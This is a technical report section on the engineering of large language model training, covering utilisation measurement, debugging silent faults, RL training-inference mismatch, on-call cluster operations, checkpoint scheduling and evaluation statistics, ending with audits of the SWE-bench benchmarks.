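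A chip can do work that the formula doesn't count. *GLM-130B* (2022), a report on an earlier model, gives a utilisation of 32.5%, or 43.3% counting every operation the chips performed. To save memory, the software discarded intermediate results and recomputed them later. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the count from six operations per parameter to eight, which accounts for the entire gap (32.5% × 8/6 = 43.3%).

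*Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that its 70-billion-parameter model processed between 430 and 710 tokens per second per chip, at 20% to 33% utilisation. At the top speed, the formula gives 6 × 70 billion × 710, or 298 trillion operations per second, which is 30% of each chip's nominal peak of 989 trillion. The reported 33% is higher, probably because it includes the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which the formula leaves out.

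Meta's engineers did not necessarily do a better job. A power limit kept the Apertus chips from ever reaching their nominal peak, and Apertus is a smaller model, trained on a different machine. Both teams' percentages also cover only periods when the software was running well. In one case, dividing the tokens by the total elapsed time lowered the Apertus rate by roughly 30%.

### Performance engineering

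Performance engineers look for time that chips spend waiting or doing avoidable work. They record how long each operation and message takes, change something, and measure again. The Apertus team grouped gradients into larger messages and adjusted the chips' memory and clock settings, among other changes. Its 70-billion-parameter model then trained about as fast as the previous version, even though the training texts were twice as long and the vocabulary was larger.

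Engineers can also rewrite kernels, the small programs that run individual operations on a chip. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes new kernels for the experts and a new way of dividing up the training state. Together these made training up to 1.71 times as fast, which would shorten a 100-day run to about 58 days at best.

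Some slowdowns come from other people's code. The Trinity team tried test versions of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library. Early versions didn't fully support the team's new chips, and later ones ran more slowly on them.

A benchmark designer could quite easily make a task of speeding up a kernel, since the new version has to give the same results as the original in less time. But a task on a single GPU would leave out the communication between chips, which is the reason for much of the work described above.

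### Finding faults

A fast program may still compute the wrong thing. A crash alerts staff to a problem, but a silent fault lets training continue with incorrect numbers. *TTrace* (2025), which presents a tool for finding silent faults, gives an example in which a faulty program's loss stayed close to that of a correct one for many steps.

Engineers also can't assume that every difference is a fault, because chips round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of addition. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. A chip that adds a thousand ones in this format, one at a time, gets 256. If four chips each add 250 ones and then combine their totals, they get 1,000. Meta's software reduces such errors by adding up gradients in a 32-bit format. Its engineers also divided the model in different ways and compared the losses, which led them to find and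 fix several numerical problems.

Reproducing a fault at small scale first usually takes the fewest resources. Engineers can build a smaller version of the model and run it with the distributed program on several chips and with a simpler, trusted program on one chip. They give both programs the same text and parameters, then compare the intermediate results. If these agree up to layer 11 and differ clearly at layer 12, the fault is probably in layer 12 or in the communication just before it.

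If the software used to work, engineers can also bisect the changes. They test the version halfway between one that works and a later one that fails, then repeat this on whichever half contains the fault. About ten tests are enough for a thousand changes. Bisecting is much harder when the fault is intermittent, because a faulty version can pass the test. A version that crashes on average once in 1,000 steps has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a crash. Engineers would have to run each version for about 3,000 steps to reduce that chance to 5%.

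A faulty machine can also cause a failure when the code is correct. Running the same calculation on another machine can show whether this has happened, provided that there is only one fault. OpenAI describes a series of crashes in its data systems that seemed impossible because strong evidence contradicted every explanation its staff could think of. The crashes had two unrelated causes: a server whose processor did arithmetic incorrectly, and an 18-year-old bug in an open-source library. Staff found both causes by collecting careful data on the crashes as a group instead of studying them one by one.

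*Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025) lists incorrect implementation, configuration errors and misuse of other software's functions as common causes of bugs in the shared software itself. How much such bugs hold back a lab is harder to establish. When an interviewer for WhyNotTV (2026) suggested to Jiayi, an infrastructure engineer at OpenAI, that whoever fixes more of them gets better training, Jiayi replied, "Maybe. I don't know. But I might guess so."

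### The summation bug in GPT-4.5

In April 2025, members of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team gave a recorded talk about training the model. They described several unexplained problems during the run whose symptoms seemed unrelated. One was a crash that occurred only once every hundred or thousand steps. In the passages Lockwood quotes, a team member says the crash was very easy to dismiss, but the team kept working on it as a matter of discipline.

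The staff voted on the most likely cause. OpenAI mostly used kernels written in Triton, a language for programming GPUs, and fell back on PyTorch's own functions only in some unimportant cases. The team first suspected its complex internal kernels, which was sensible because far fewer people had tested them than PyTorch's functions (Hamamoto, 2026, *Behind GPT-4.5*).

The correct explanation got the fewest votes, according to quotations in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*. The fault was in torch.sum, the PyTorch function that adds numbers together. Someone reading the code noticed a path that most users would probably never trigger but that OpenAI's run did. Certain data sent the function down this path, where it accessed memory incorrectly. The engineers traced the fault to one line, and when they fixed it, the other outstanding problems disappeared too.

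It isn't clear how silent this bug was. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* refers to "silent correctness failures", but the quotes from the team describe a crash. Both could be right, because a program that reads the wrong memory may crash or continue with a wrong number. These accounts also don't measure how much the bug harmed the model, if at all.

Another summation error caused no crash and left the loss looking plausible. When a batch is too large for memory, the program processes it in groups and combines their gradients. Some software averaged the loss within each group and then averaged those averages. Suppose one group has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2, and another has 900 with an average loss of 4. The average of the averages is 3.0, but the correct average over all the tokens is 3.8, because each token in the small group has been given nine times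 as much influence as one in the large group. Daniel Han of Unsloth, a company that distributes corrected models and training software, explains the error in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026). He says fixing it raised accuracy by 1–3%, though this is a vendor's estimate of the value of its own work.

### When generation and training disagree

Reinforcement learning needs more complicated software than pre-training does. Each time the training program updates the model on a batch of scored attempts, the software has to send the new parameters to every copy of the model that is generating more attempts. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, that means moving 810 gigabytes to each copy.

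Teams usually use separate programs for generation and training because generation produces one token at a time and reuses earlier calculations, while training can process a whole finished attempt at once. The programs may also divide the model among chips differently.

Engineers also have to decide whether to wait for slow attempts to finish before training continues. Waiting leaves many chips idle, but if generation continues during training, some attempts come from an older version of the model. The documentation for verl, a library for reinforcement learning, describes ways to correct for this lag.

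Even without any lag, the two programs can compute different probabilities for the same tokens when running the same model. Yao, Liu and colleagues found that vLLM, a popular generation program, gave certain tokens a probability of 1, while a training program with identical parameters gave them 0. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes such differences to the programs' kernels, their numerical precision and the order in which they add numbers.

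The disagreement matters because the training algorithm assumes that the attempts came from the model it is updating. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) uses a setup in which the two programs' probabilities match exactly, to separate the effect of numerical differences from the effect of lag. It finds that small disagreements about individual tokens can by themselves make training collapse. A researcher who saw only the collapse might reasonably blame the learning rate or the algorithm, and spend days adjusting those instead.

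One remedy is to give each token a weight,

w = min(p_train / p_gen, C),

where p_train and p_gen are the probabilities from the training and generation programs, and C is a cap. If the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.04, the token gets a weight of 0.5. If they are 0.06 and 0.01, the ratio is 6, but a cap of 2 limits the weight to 2, so that a few extreme tokens don't dominate the update. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* reports that this method stabilises training and improves its quality.

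The correction is incomplete because it adjusts the probability of each token but not that of the text before it. If the generation program makes every token in a 10,000-token attempt 0.1% more likely than the training program does, it makes the whole attempt about 22,000 times as likely. In practice the errors partly cancel out, but an engineer can't rely on that.

Teams can also try to remove the disagreement at its source. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes several ways to do this, including matching the kernels in the two programs and using a more precise 16-bit format in both. For mixture-of-experts models, the software can record which experts the model used during generation and use the same ones in training. A much simpler cause is sometimes tokenization, because software that turns an attempt into text and back may split it into different tokens. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference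 Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the obvious fix of passing the original tokens straight to the training program.

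## Operating clusters and supervising large runs

Large training runs need supervision even when the software is correct, because machines break, networks fail, and the loss sometimes jumps for no obvious reason. Labs therefore keep engineers on call at all hours. Epoch AI lists this work under "Run".

### An on-call shift

Published accounts describe alarms and repairs in much more detail than whole shifts, so this picture of a shift combines several runs.

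The engineer watches the loss, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradients) and the training speed, while software checks the machines. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, ByteRobust. It detects an operating-system crash within 2 seconds, an overheating GPU within 10, and a dead network card within 30. It also reacts to a fivefold rise in loss or gradient norm, and to ten minutes without traffic between machines.

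The monitor in *K2-Horizon* is simpler. Every 30 minutes it reads the last 35 minutes of loss values. If ten consecutive steps were all above 0.97 and at least one was above 1.2, it restarts the run from a checkpoint saved before the trouble began. A looser test only sends a notification. Staff have to adjust these thresholds when the normal loss changes. The largest model's loss averaged 0.88 at the end of its first phase of pre-training, but at step 50,000 of the second phase, which used different data, it was still about 1.01, above the 0.97 threshold.

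Engineers get little warning of spikes, so they mostly have to react to them. The K2 Team found that the gradient norm gave a clear signal only in the last ten steps before a spike. Many spikes need no response. Half the spikes in the first phase lasted four steps or fewer, and *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an earlier model from the same institute, reports rolling back only when a spike passed a preset threshold.

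Slow machines are harder to notice than broken ones. Every GPU has to wait for the slowest, so one bad machine can make the whole cluster look slow. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) explains that Meta finds the slow machine by looking at how long each GPU spends communicating. The slow one usually spends the least time, because it arrives last and the others have been waiting for it. Slowdowns can also happen without a faulty machine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that training speed varied by 1–2% over the day because midday heat affected the chips.

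### Finding the cause

The symptom alone often doesn't show whether the hardware or the code is at fault. Wan and colleagues traced three symptoms in a month of ByteDance's large jobs to their causes:

| Symptom | Infrastructure | User code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Job stops making progress | 21 | 5 |
| Program accesses memory it shouldn't | 21 | 41 |
| Result is "not a number" (NaN) | 3 | 1 |

ByteRobust therefore works by elimination:

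1. If a check clearly points to one machine, remove it and restart.
2. Otherwise, stop the job and run tests suited to the error. For a communication error, these cover the GPUs, then the connections inside each machine, then those between machines.
3. If every test passes, assume that the fault was temporary and restart.
4. If the job fails again, go back to an earlier version of the code.
5. If that fails too, replay a smaller version of the job on groups of machines.

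The last step can find a machine that occasionally calculates wrongly but passes ordinary tests. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. The system first splits them into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. It then regroups them by their remainder after division by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method works if there is one faulty machine and the fault recurs during the replay.

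Faults in the data tend to recur at the same point in the text, whichever machines process it. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two early loss spikes to unusually repetitive text, such as a single token repeated throughout a sequence. In the same run, the loss dipped 16 times per phase at regular intervals. Each phase used 16 similar portions of data, with duplicate documents at roughly the same place in each.

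An optimisation fault can look similar, but it also depends on the state of the model. Near step 199,555 of the first phase, the loss of the largest K2-Horizon model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it, which a random hardware fault is unlikely to cause. The run got past this point after going back to step 196,000. If it read the same text again, the text alone can't have caused the spike. Two of the team's smaller models trained on identical batches in the same order, but one needed 43 rollbacks and the other 13, which also suggests that the model's state matters as well as the data.

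### Restarting, rolling back and changing settings

Engineers can usually recover from a machine failure by restarting from the latest checkpoint. After a loss spike, they may have to go back further, because the latest checkpoint may already contain the problem. The deepest rollback of the largest K2-Horizon model discarded 4,217 steps, or about 141 billion tokens of training, which was just under 1% of the run.

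If rolling back doesn't help, staff can skip a suspicious batch of data or change a setting. This takes more judgement because it changes the training recipe mid-run. The best-known examples come from OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model Meta trained on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that when the loss diverged, the team lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

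They had to choose that checkpoint carefully. The software multiplied the loss by a scaling factor so that small gradients wouldn't round to zero, and a collapse in this factor often accompanied divergence. The team looked for a checkpoint where the factor was still at least 1, and after which the values in the model's final layer would shrink instead of growing without limit. The team made other research decisions during this expensive run. It lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3, and at one point it switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and it switched back.

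### Machines, storage and handover

A large cluster usually has a scheduler, a program that assigns machines to jobs. When a run fails on a shared cluster, the scheduler can give its machines to another user's job. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes staff submitting a new job by hand after every error and, once other users had arrived, waiting for enough machines to become free. It notes that engineers can reduce this work by queueing follow-up jobs in advance.

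Spare machines shorten the wait when hardware fails. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports keeping four spares for a run on 60 machines and having hardware problems almost every week. ByteDance uses past failure rates to calculate how many spares will be enough 99% of the time. Wan and colleagues needed only four for a job on 1,024 machines, because machines rarely fail at the same time. ByteDance's ByteRobust system sometimes removes a group of eight machines when only one or two are faulty, because finding the exact ones would leave thousands of GPUs idle.

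Teams also need to plan which checkpoints to keep and where to store them. The K2 Team deletes most old checkpoints but usually keeps one every 5,000 steps, and copies completed checkpoints to a separate storage service. ByteDance keeps recent checkpoints in the memory of the training machines. It backs up each one outside its group of machines, so removing the group doesn't destroy both copies.

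The network accounts for more of the delay as clusters grow. Salpekar and colleagues report that setting up the connections between GPUs takes 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000.

An engineer starting a shift needs to know which machines are out of service, which checkpoints are suspect and which code changes are waiting to be applied. ByteRobust holds non-urgent changes until the next failure, for up to 24 hours by default, so a restart after a hardware fault may also introduce new code. The public sources contain very little about how engineers pass this information on, but Meta released a 114-page logbook of the on-call work on OPT-175B. *opt 175b*, a page of notes on the model, calls the logbook a unique view of large-scale training.

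### How often to save a checkpoint

Saving too often wastes time on saving, and saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Let *d* be the time that each save stops training, *T* the time between saves, and *M* the average time between failures. Saving takes up a share d/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so repeated work takes up about T/(2M). The total is smallest when

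T = √(2dM),

which is known as Young's rule.

Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or one every 3.1 hours (186 minutes). If a save takes one minute, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes. Shorter pauses make more frequent saving worthwhile:

| Pause for each save | Best interval | Time lost to saving and repeated work |
|---:|---:|---:|
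| 1 minute | 19 minutes | 10.4% |
| 10 seconds | 7.9 minutes | 4.2% |
| 1 second | 2.5 minutes | 1.3% |
| 0.02 seconds | 21 seconds | 0.2% |

The one-minute figure is an assumption, and probably too high for Meta, because it would mean losing more than 10% of the time before counting restarts, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports over 90% effective training time. The last row uses the pause that Wan and colleagues measured on more than 16,000 GPUs with their in-memory method. They save after every step, which is roughly what the rule recommends if a step takes about 20 seconds.

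The rule assumes that failures occur at random at a constant rate, that staff or software notice them immediately, and that the pause is short compared with the time between failures. Restart time doesn't affect the best interval, because every failure adds the same restart time whatever the interval. The rule also assumes that the latest checkpoint is good, but a loss spike or a silent hardware fault can make this false, so teams have to keep older checkpoints as well as save new ones often.

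### OPT-175B and Llama 3

Meta's two records suggest that the work changed considerably between 2022 and 2024.

| | OPT-175B | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Period | About two months | 54 days |
| GPUs | 992 | About 16,000 |
| Interruptions | At least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones, all for hardware | 47 planned and 419 unexpected |
| Human involvement | At least 35 manual restarts | Three cases of significant manual intervention |
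| Effective training time | About 52–59% (an outside estimate) | Over 90% |

For each manual restart of OPT-175B, staff paused the run, tested the machines, set aside the bad ones and resumed from a checkpoint. More than 100 machines were replaced in two months, although the run needed only about 124 at a time, assuming eight GPUs in each. *opt 175b* estimates effective time by comparing the theoretical training time with the days that passed, so slow or repeated steps count as lost time along with stoppages.

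The most common causes of unexpected interruptions in Llama 3's training were faulty GPUs (148), GPU memory (72), software bugs (54), and network switches and cables (35). All the GPU categories together account for 268 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, or 64%. Meta reports 58.7%, apparently because the percentage printed for faulty GPUs doesn't match the count. Meta also reports few loss spikes and no interventions to correct divergence.

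Per GPU per day, Llama 3's training had less than a hundredth as many "significant" human interventions as OPT-175B's had manual restarts. The comparison exaggerates the improvement, because a routine manual restart might not count as significant. Still, 416 of Llama 3's 419 interruptions apparently needed no significant intervention, which is hard to explain without much better automation.

### Has automation made the work small?

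Newer evidence supports the claim that software can handle most interruptions. ByteRobust kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs training for up to 97% of the time. Wan and colleagues report that, across 19 large jobs, immediately removing a machine resolved 33% of failures, retrying resolved another 23%, and only 1% needed the replay test.

But the remaining failures can take far longer. ByteRobust resolved errors from Nvidia's GPU software in 93 seconds on average, compared with 71 minutes for NaN values. In another case, it removed six machines from a stalled job and restarted training. Background testing then took several days to establish that two of the six had defective GPU cores.

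Meta's experience with a later job on about 32,000 GPUs was similar. The job trained for 95–97% of the time, and automation dealt with most hardware faults. But 37 interruptions, about 5% of the total, involved numerical errors or silently corrupted data. Salpekar and colleagues say these often required manual investigation lasting several hours to several days. Staff eventually traced all 37 to seven machines. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. Staff worked out which machine held those parameters and used diagnostic tools to confirm the fault.

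Meta has also automated part of the diagnosis. In tests with about 1,500 deliberately introduced failures, its tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time. A benchmark could use such failures as tasks because the answers are known, but it would be a weaker test of diagnosing faults that nobody had thought to introduce.

Some recent runs also had little trouble with their loss. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports a single loss spike in all of pre-training. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes further training of existing models on biological data, reports several spikes that passed without any rollback. Its team tested checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike and found no meaningful damage. A smooth run can still take work, though. The Step team credits theirs to detailed monitoring and the fixes that followed.

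A loss curve can also leave out spikes if it shows only the steps that led to the final model. In the first phase of the largest K2-Horizon model's pre-training, 69% of spikes occurred in stretches of training that the team later discarded. This model needed frequent rollbacks, while four of the team's five smaller models were much more stable. Some runs in 2026 need no rollbacks, but others do.

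Larger clusters may undo some of the gains. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes. Each recovery takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. Their method keeps the rest of the cluster training while one group recovers, which cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises effective training time to 80%. The 18-minute figure may not apply to every cluster. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. At that rate, a 100,000-GPU cluster with eight GPUs per server would fail about every 50 minutes.

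Most of these results come from the companies that built the recovery systems. *FailBench* (2026), which presents a common test for such systems, notes that no published study had compared them across different training setups on the same cluster with the same faults. We therefore can't tell how much of ByteDance's or Meta's success comes from its software and how much from its machines.

People also interrupt runs on purpose. In three months, ByteDance recorded 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data, 17% of all incidents on its platform. Such changes made one large job 25% faster and another 58% faster. ByteRobust makes each change quicker to install, but someone still has to write it and decide whether it's worth the risk. Engineers also have to build and maintain ByteRobust, whose main parts contain about 40,000 lines of code.

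Published logs give the number of restarts but not the hours people worked. Suppose that three serious interruptions, out of Llama 3's 419, each occupied four senior engineers for two eight-hour days, and that each of the other 416 took five minutes of one person's attention. The serious interruptions would take 192 hours in total and the others about 35, so less than 1% of the interruptions would account for about 85% of the time spent responding. Keeping one person on call throughout the 54 days would add 1,296 hours of availability, though that person might sleep or write other code for some of that time.

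## Building and running evaluations

Engineers supervising a training run can see from the loss whether training is stable, but the loss is a poor guide to whether the model is improving at maths or code, so they need evaluations to measure that. Staff also use evaluations to choose between training recipes and to decide whether a finished model is safe to release.

### Steering, choosing and releasing

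The first use of evaluations is to steer a training run by testing its checkpoints. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how developers restarted the training of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, after 1 trillion tokens. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), a summary of the playbook, the model was performing worse than they expected. The cause was a bug in the tensor parallelism that started chips sharing a layer from the same random seed, when each needed its own. The restart and the debugging used 46,080 GPU-hours, a sixth as much as the main run.

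Staff test checkpoints repeatedly, so the tests have to use little compute. This is harder in post-training because reasoning models write long answers. At one stage, Ettinger and colleagues trained an Olmo 3 model with four learning rates for 36 hours, then spent about 12 hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints.

Choosing between recipes requires more sensitive tests, because the candidates may differ by only a point or two. A team that makes hundreds of choices using the same benchmarks also risks overfitting, because it will partly select a recipe that suits those benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues therefore set aside four benchmarks that they didn't run on Olmo 3 before its release.

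Decisions about release and safety measures depend more on a model's absolute capabilities. OpenAI tracks coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. A test that wrongly rejects some correct solutions could make a capable model look harmless in a safety decision, even though the same fault may do little harm in a comparison of two recipes, where it may lower both scores equally.

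### From a question to a score

A harness for testing agents has roughly eight parts. Labs rarely publish who maintains each one, so the last column is inferred from the skills involved.

| Part | What it does | Likely maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt format | Turns a question into the text the model receives | Evaluation researchers |
| Model serving | Runs the model and returns its output | Inference engineers |
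| Sandbox | Provides an isolated computer with the right files | Infrastructure engineers |
| Tools | Let the model run commands and edit files | Engineers who build agent software |
| Time limits | Stop attempts that take too long | Evaluation engineers, following the test's designers |
| Grader | Scores each attempt | The test's designers, often outside the lab |
| Storage | Keeps the attempts and scores | Infrastructure engineers |
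| Dashboard | Displays scores by model and checkpoint | Evaluation engineers |

The same model can score differently when the prompt format changes. In a multiple-choice test, the harness can list the options and ask for a letter, or it can leave the options out and compare the probability the model assigns to each full answer. Models early in training do poorly with lettered options, so Hugging Face used the second format for small experiments and added the first in the main run. With the second format, the harness divides each answer's log probability by the answer's length in characters so that short answers have no advantage.

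Testing agents takes more equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench*, each task in that benchmark is a folder with an instruction, a container and a test script. The harness starts the container, passes the instruction to the agent, and runs the script when the agent finishes or runs out of time. Engineers also have to make sure the sandbox is isolated, since misconfigured test environments caused real security incidents in 2026.

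The agent program, which is the software that connects a model to its tools, can matter more than the choice of model. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested the open model Devstral-2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing problems in real software. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one agent program and 34.9% with another. A score therefore describes a combination of model and agent program, and Epoch AI reports its Terminal-Bench results for each combination.

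Hugging Face recommends trying to reproduce a published score before relying on a new harness, and reading some of the model's answers to check that the harness extracts them correctly. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety reproduced OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4. Its staff also found and fixed several faults in the framework they were using.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

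Even a perfect harness gives uncertain scores, because a test contains a limited number of questions. Suppose a test has *n* questions, drawn at random from all those its designers might have written, and a model answers a share *p* of them correctly. The standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 50% on a 500-question benchmark has a standard error of √(0.25/500), or 2.2 percentage points. If staff independently test two models that score near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or 3.2 points. The gap needed for 95% confidence is 1.96 times that, or about 6 points.

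The formula also assumes that the questions are unrelated. MGSM, a maths test, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten languages each. A model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for this raised the standard error for Anthropic's models from 0.86 to 1.62 points.

Staff can detect smaller differences by giving both models the same questions and comparing the results question by question. In this invented example, model A scores 55% and model B scores 50%:

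| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| A right | 225 | 50 |
| A wrong | 25 | 200 |

The two models got the same result on 425 of the 500 questions, so only the other 75 contribute to the 5-point gap between their scores. The standard error of the paired difference is √((75/500 − 0.05²)/500), or 1.7 points, so a gap of 3.4 points would be convincing. If we treated the scores as independent, a 5-point gap would be too small.

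Miller gives the general formula,

SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. Pairing helps whenever *r* is positive, which it usually is, because models tend to find the same questions hard. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a very large number of pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to that of a single model's score. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and means that a test with 500 questions can typically detect a gap of about 4.4 points.

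Staff can reduce the error further by having the model answer each question several times and averaging the scores. Wang distinguishes noise due to the choice of questions from noise due to the model, which may answer the same question differently each time. Averaging reduces only the second kind, but that is often the larger. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, the smallest detectable gap is 11 points with independent scores, 8 with pairing, and 2–4 with both pairing and averaging.

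This second kind of noise is large for agents. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, agent program and settings on SWE-bench Verified, running each ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. A combination's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard error above already includes this variation, so the two shouldn't be added together, but the size of the gap shows how misleading a single run can be.

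Results still varied with the model's temperature set to zero, which makes it always pick the most probable next token. This was partly because the serving software's rounding errors depend on how it groups requests. The setting also changed what was being measured. With one agent program, the score of a model called DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller had warned against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, since it can bias the score.

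### Machine resources

Adding questions and attempts doesn't correct errors caused by the machines running the evaluation. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an investigation that began when the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of errors in the computing cluster, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

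The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's cluster treated these amounts as strict limits and shut down any container that exceeded its memory limit, even briefly. The leaderboard's system allowed containers to exceed the recommended amounts temporarily.

Anthropic's staff then ran the same Claude model on the same tasks with six resource settings, from the strict limits to no limits. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

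Fewer crashes explain only part of this increase. Tripling the resources cut the error rate to 2.1%, but the change in the success rate was within the noise, because most of the agents that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limits cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the success rate rose by almost 4 points. The extra resources made some tasks easier. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a large collection of Python libraries. Under tight limits, the container runs out of memory before these models have written any of their solution, while a model that writes the mathematics from scratch can succeed.

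The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models but hasn't rigorously tested other companies' models. Its staff have also noticed that scores vary with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, though they haven't measured this.

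Anthropic recommends setting two resource levels for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher limit, chosen so that the score is about the same at both. It suggests treating leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points sceptically unless the setups match. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to reset the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0.

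### Tests that predict results at larger scale

A precise test can still be useless for choosing a training recipe if the recipe that produces the best small model doesn't produce the best large one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for features of a benchmark that make small experiments reliable. They used models trained on 25 datasets. For each pair of datasets, they checked whether the small models ranked in the same order as models with about 1 billion parameters. They call the share of pairs in the same order "decision accuracy", which would be 50% by guessing.

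They also measured two properties of each benchmark:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores / their average

Signal is measured across different models, and noise across successive checkpoints of the same model. The ratio of signal to noise predicted decision accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.79, but neither did alone. This makes sense because a two-point gap between datasets means little if a model's score moves by two points from one checkpoint to the next.

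Changing how a benchmark is scored can greatly improve this ratio. A model with 150 million parameters solves almost none of the problems in Minerva MATH, a set of difficult maths questions. Ranking such models by the number of correct answers gave a decision accuracy of 51%, little better than a coin toss. When the researchers instead measured how much probability each model gave to the correct answer, in bits per byte of text, decision accuracy rose to 90%. However, they scored the large models this way too, so the 90% refers to predicting the large models' bits per byte and doesn't establish that the models ranked higher would solve more problems.

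Larger tests aren't always better. MMLU covers 57 subjects, but a selection of 16 had a better signal-to-noise ratio than the full test and raised decision accuracy by 2.6 points. Some of the noise may come from mistakes in the questions. Of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors, 10 were also among the 20 with the lowest signal-to-noise ratios.

Ettinger and colleagues applied this method to Olmo 3. They built one suite for small experiments, scored in bits per byte, and another for the main run and mid-training. They dropped BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, because models tended to swing between answering mostly yes and mostly no. Hugging Face dropped SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, as too noisy. In Heineman and colleagues' experiments, ordinary accuracy on SocialIQA ranked only 55% of pairs correctly.

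It is less clear which tests would work for a frontier lab. The largest models in the ranking experiment had about 1 billion parameters, and the target model in a related experiment on predicting scores had 13 billion. A lab would have to repeat the work at its own scale, where running enough large models to check the predictions is very expensive.

### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

Tests also need maintenance after release. SWE-bench, published in 2023, takes its problems and tests from open-source Python projects, much as developers do when they build coding environments for training. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these problems, with three experts assigned to each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

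Many faults survived this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- 35.5% had tests that demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions.
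- 18.8% had tests for features that the instructions didn't mention.
- 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% isn't the defect rate for the whole benchmark. That is about 82 defective problems, or 16% of the full set. If all 82 were impossible and the rest were sound, a perfect model would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

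Some models could pass the faulty tests anyway, because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one task, it mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but the instructions didn't, and correctly linked the parameter to a later version of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks.

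OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers its 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers reviewed the flagged tasks separately and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

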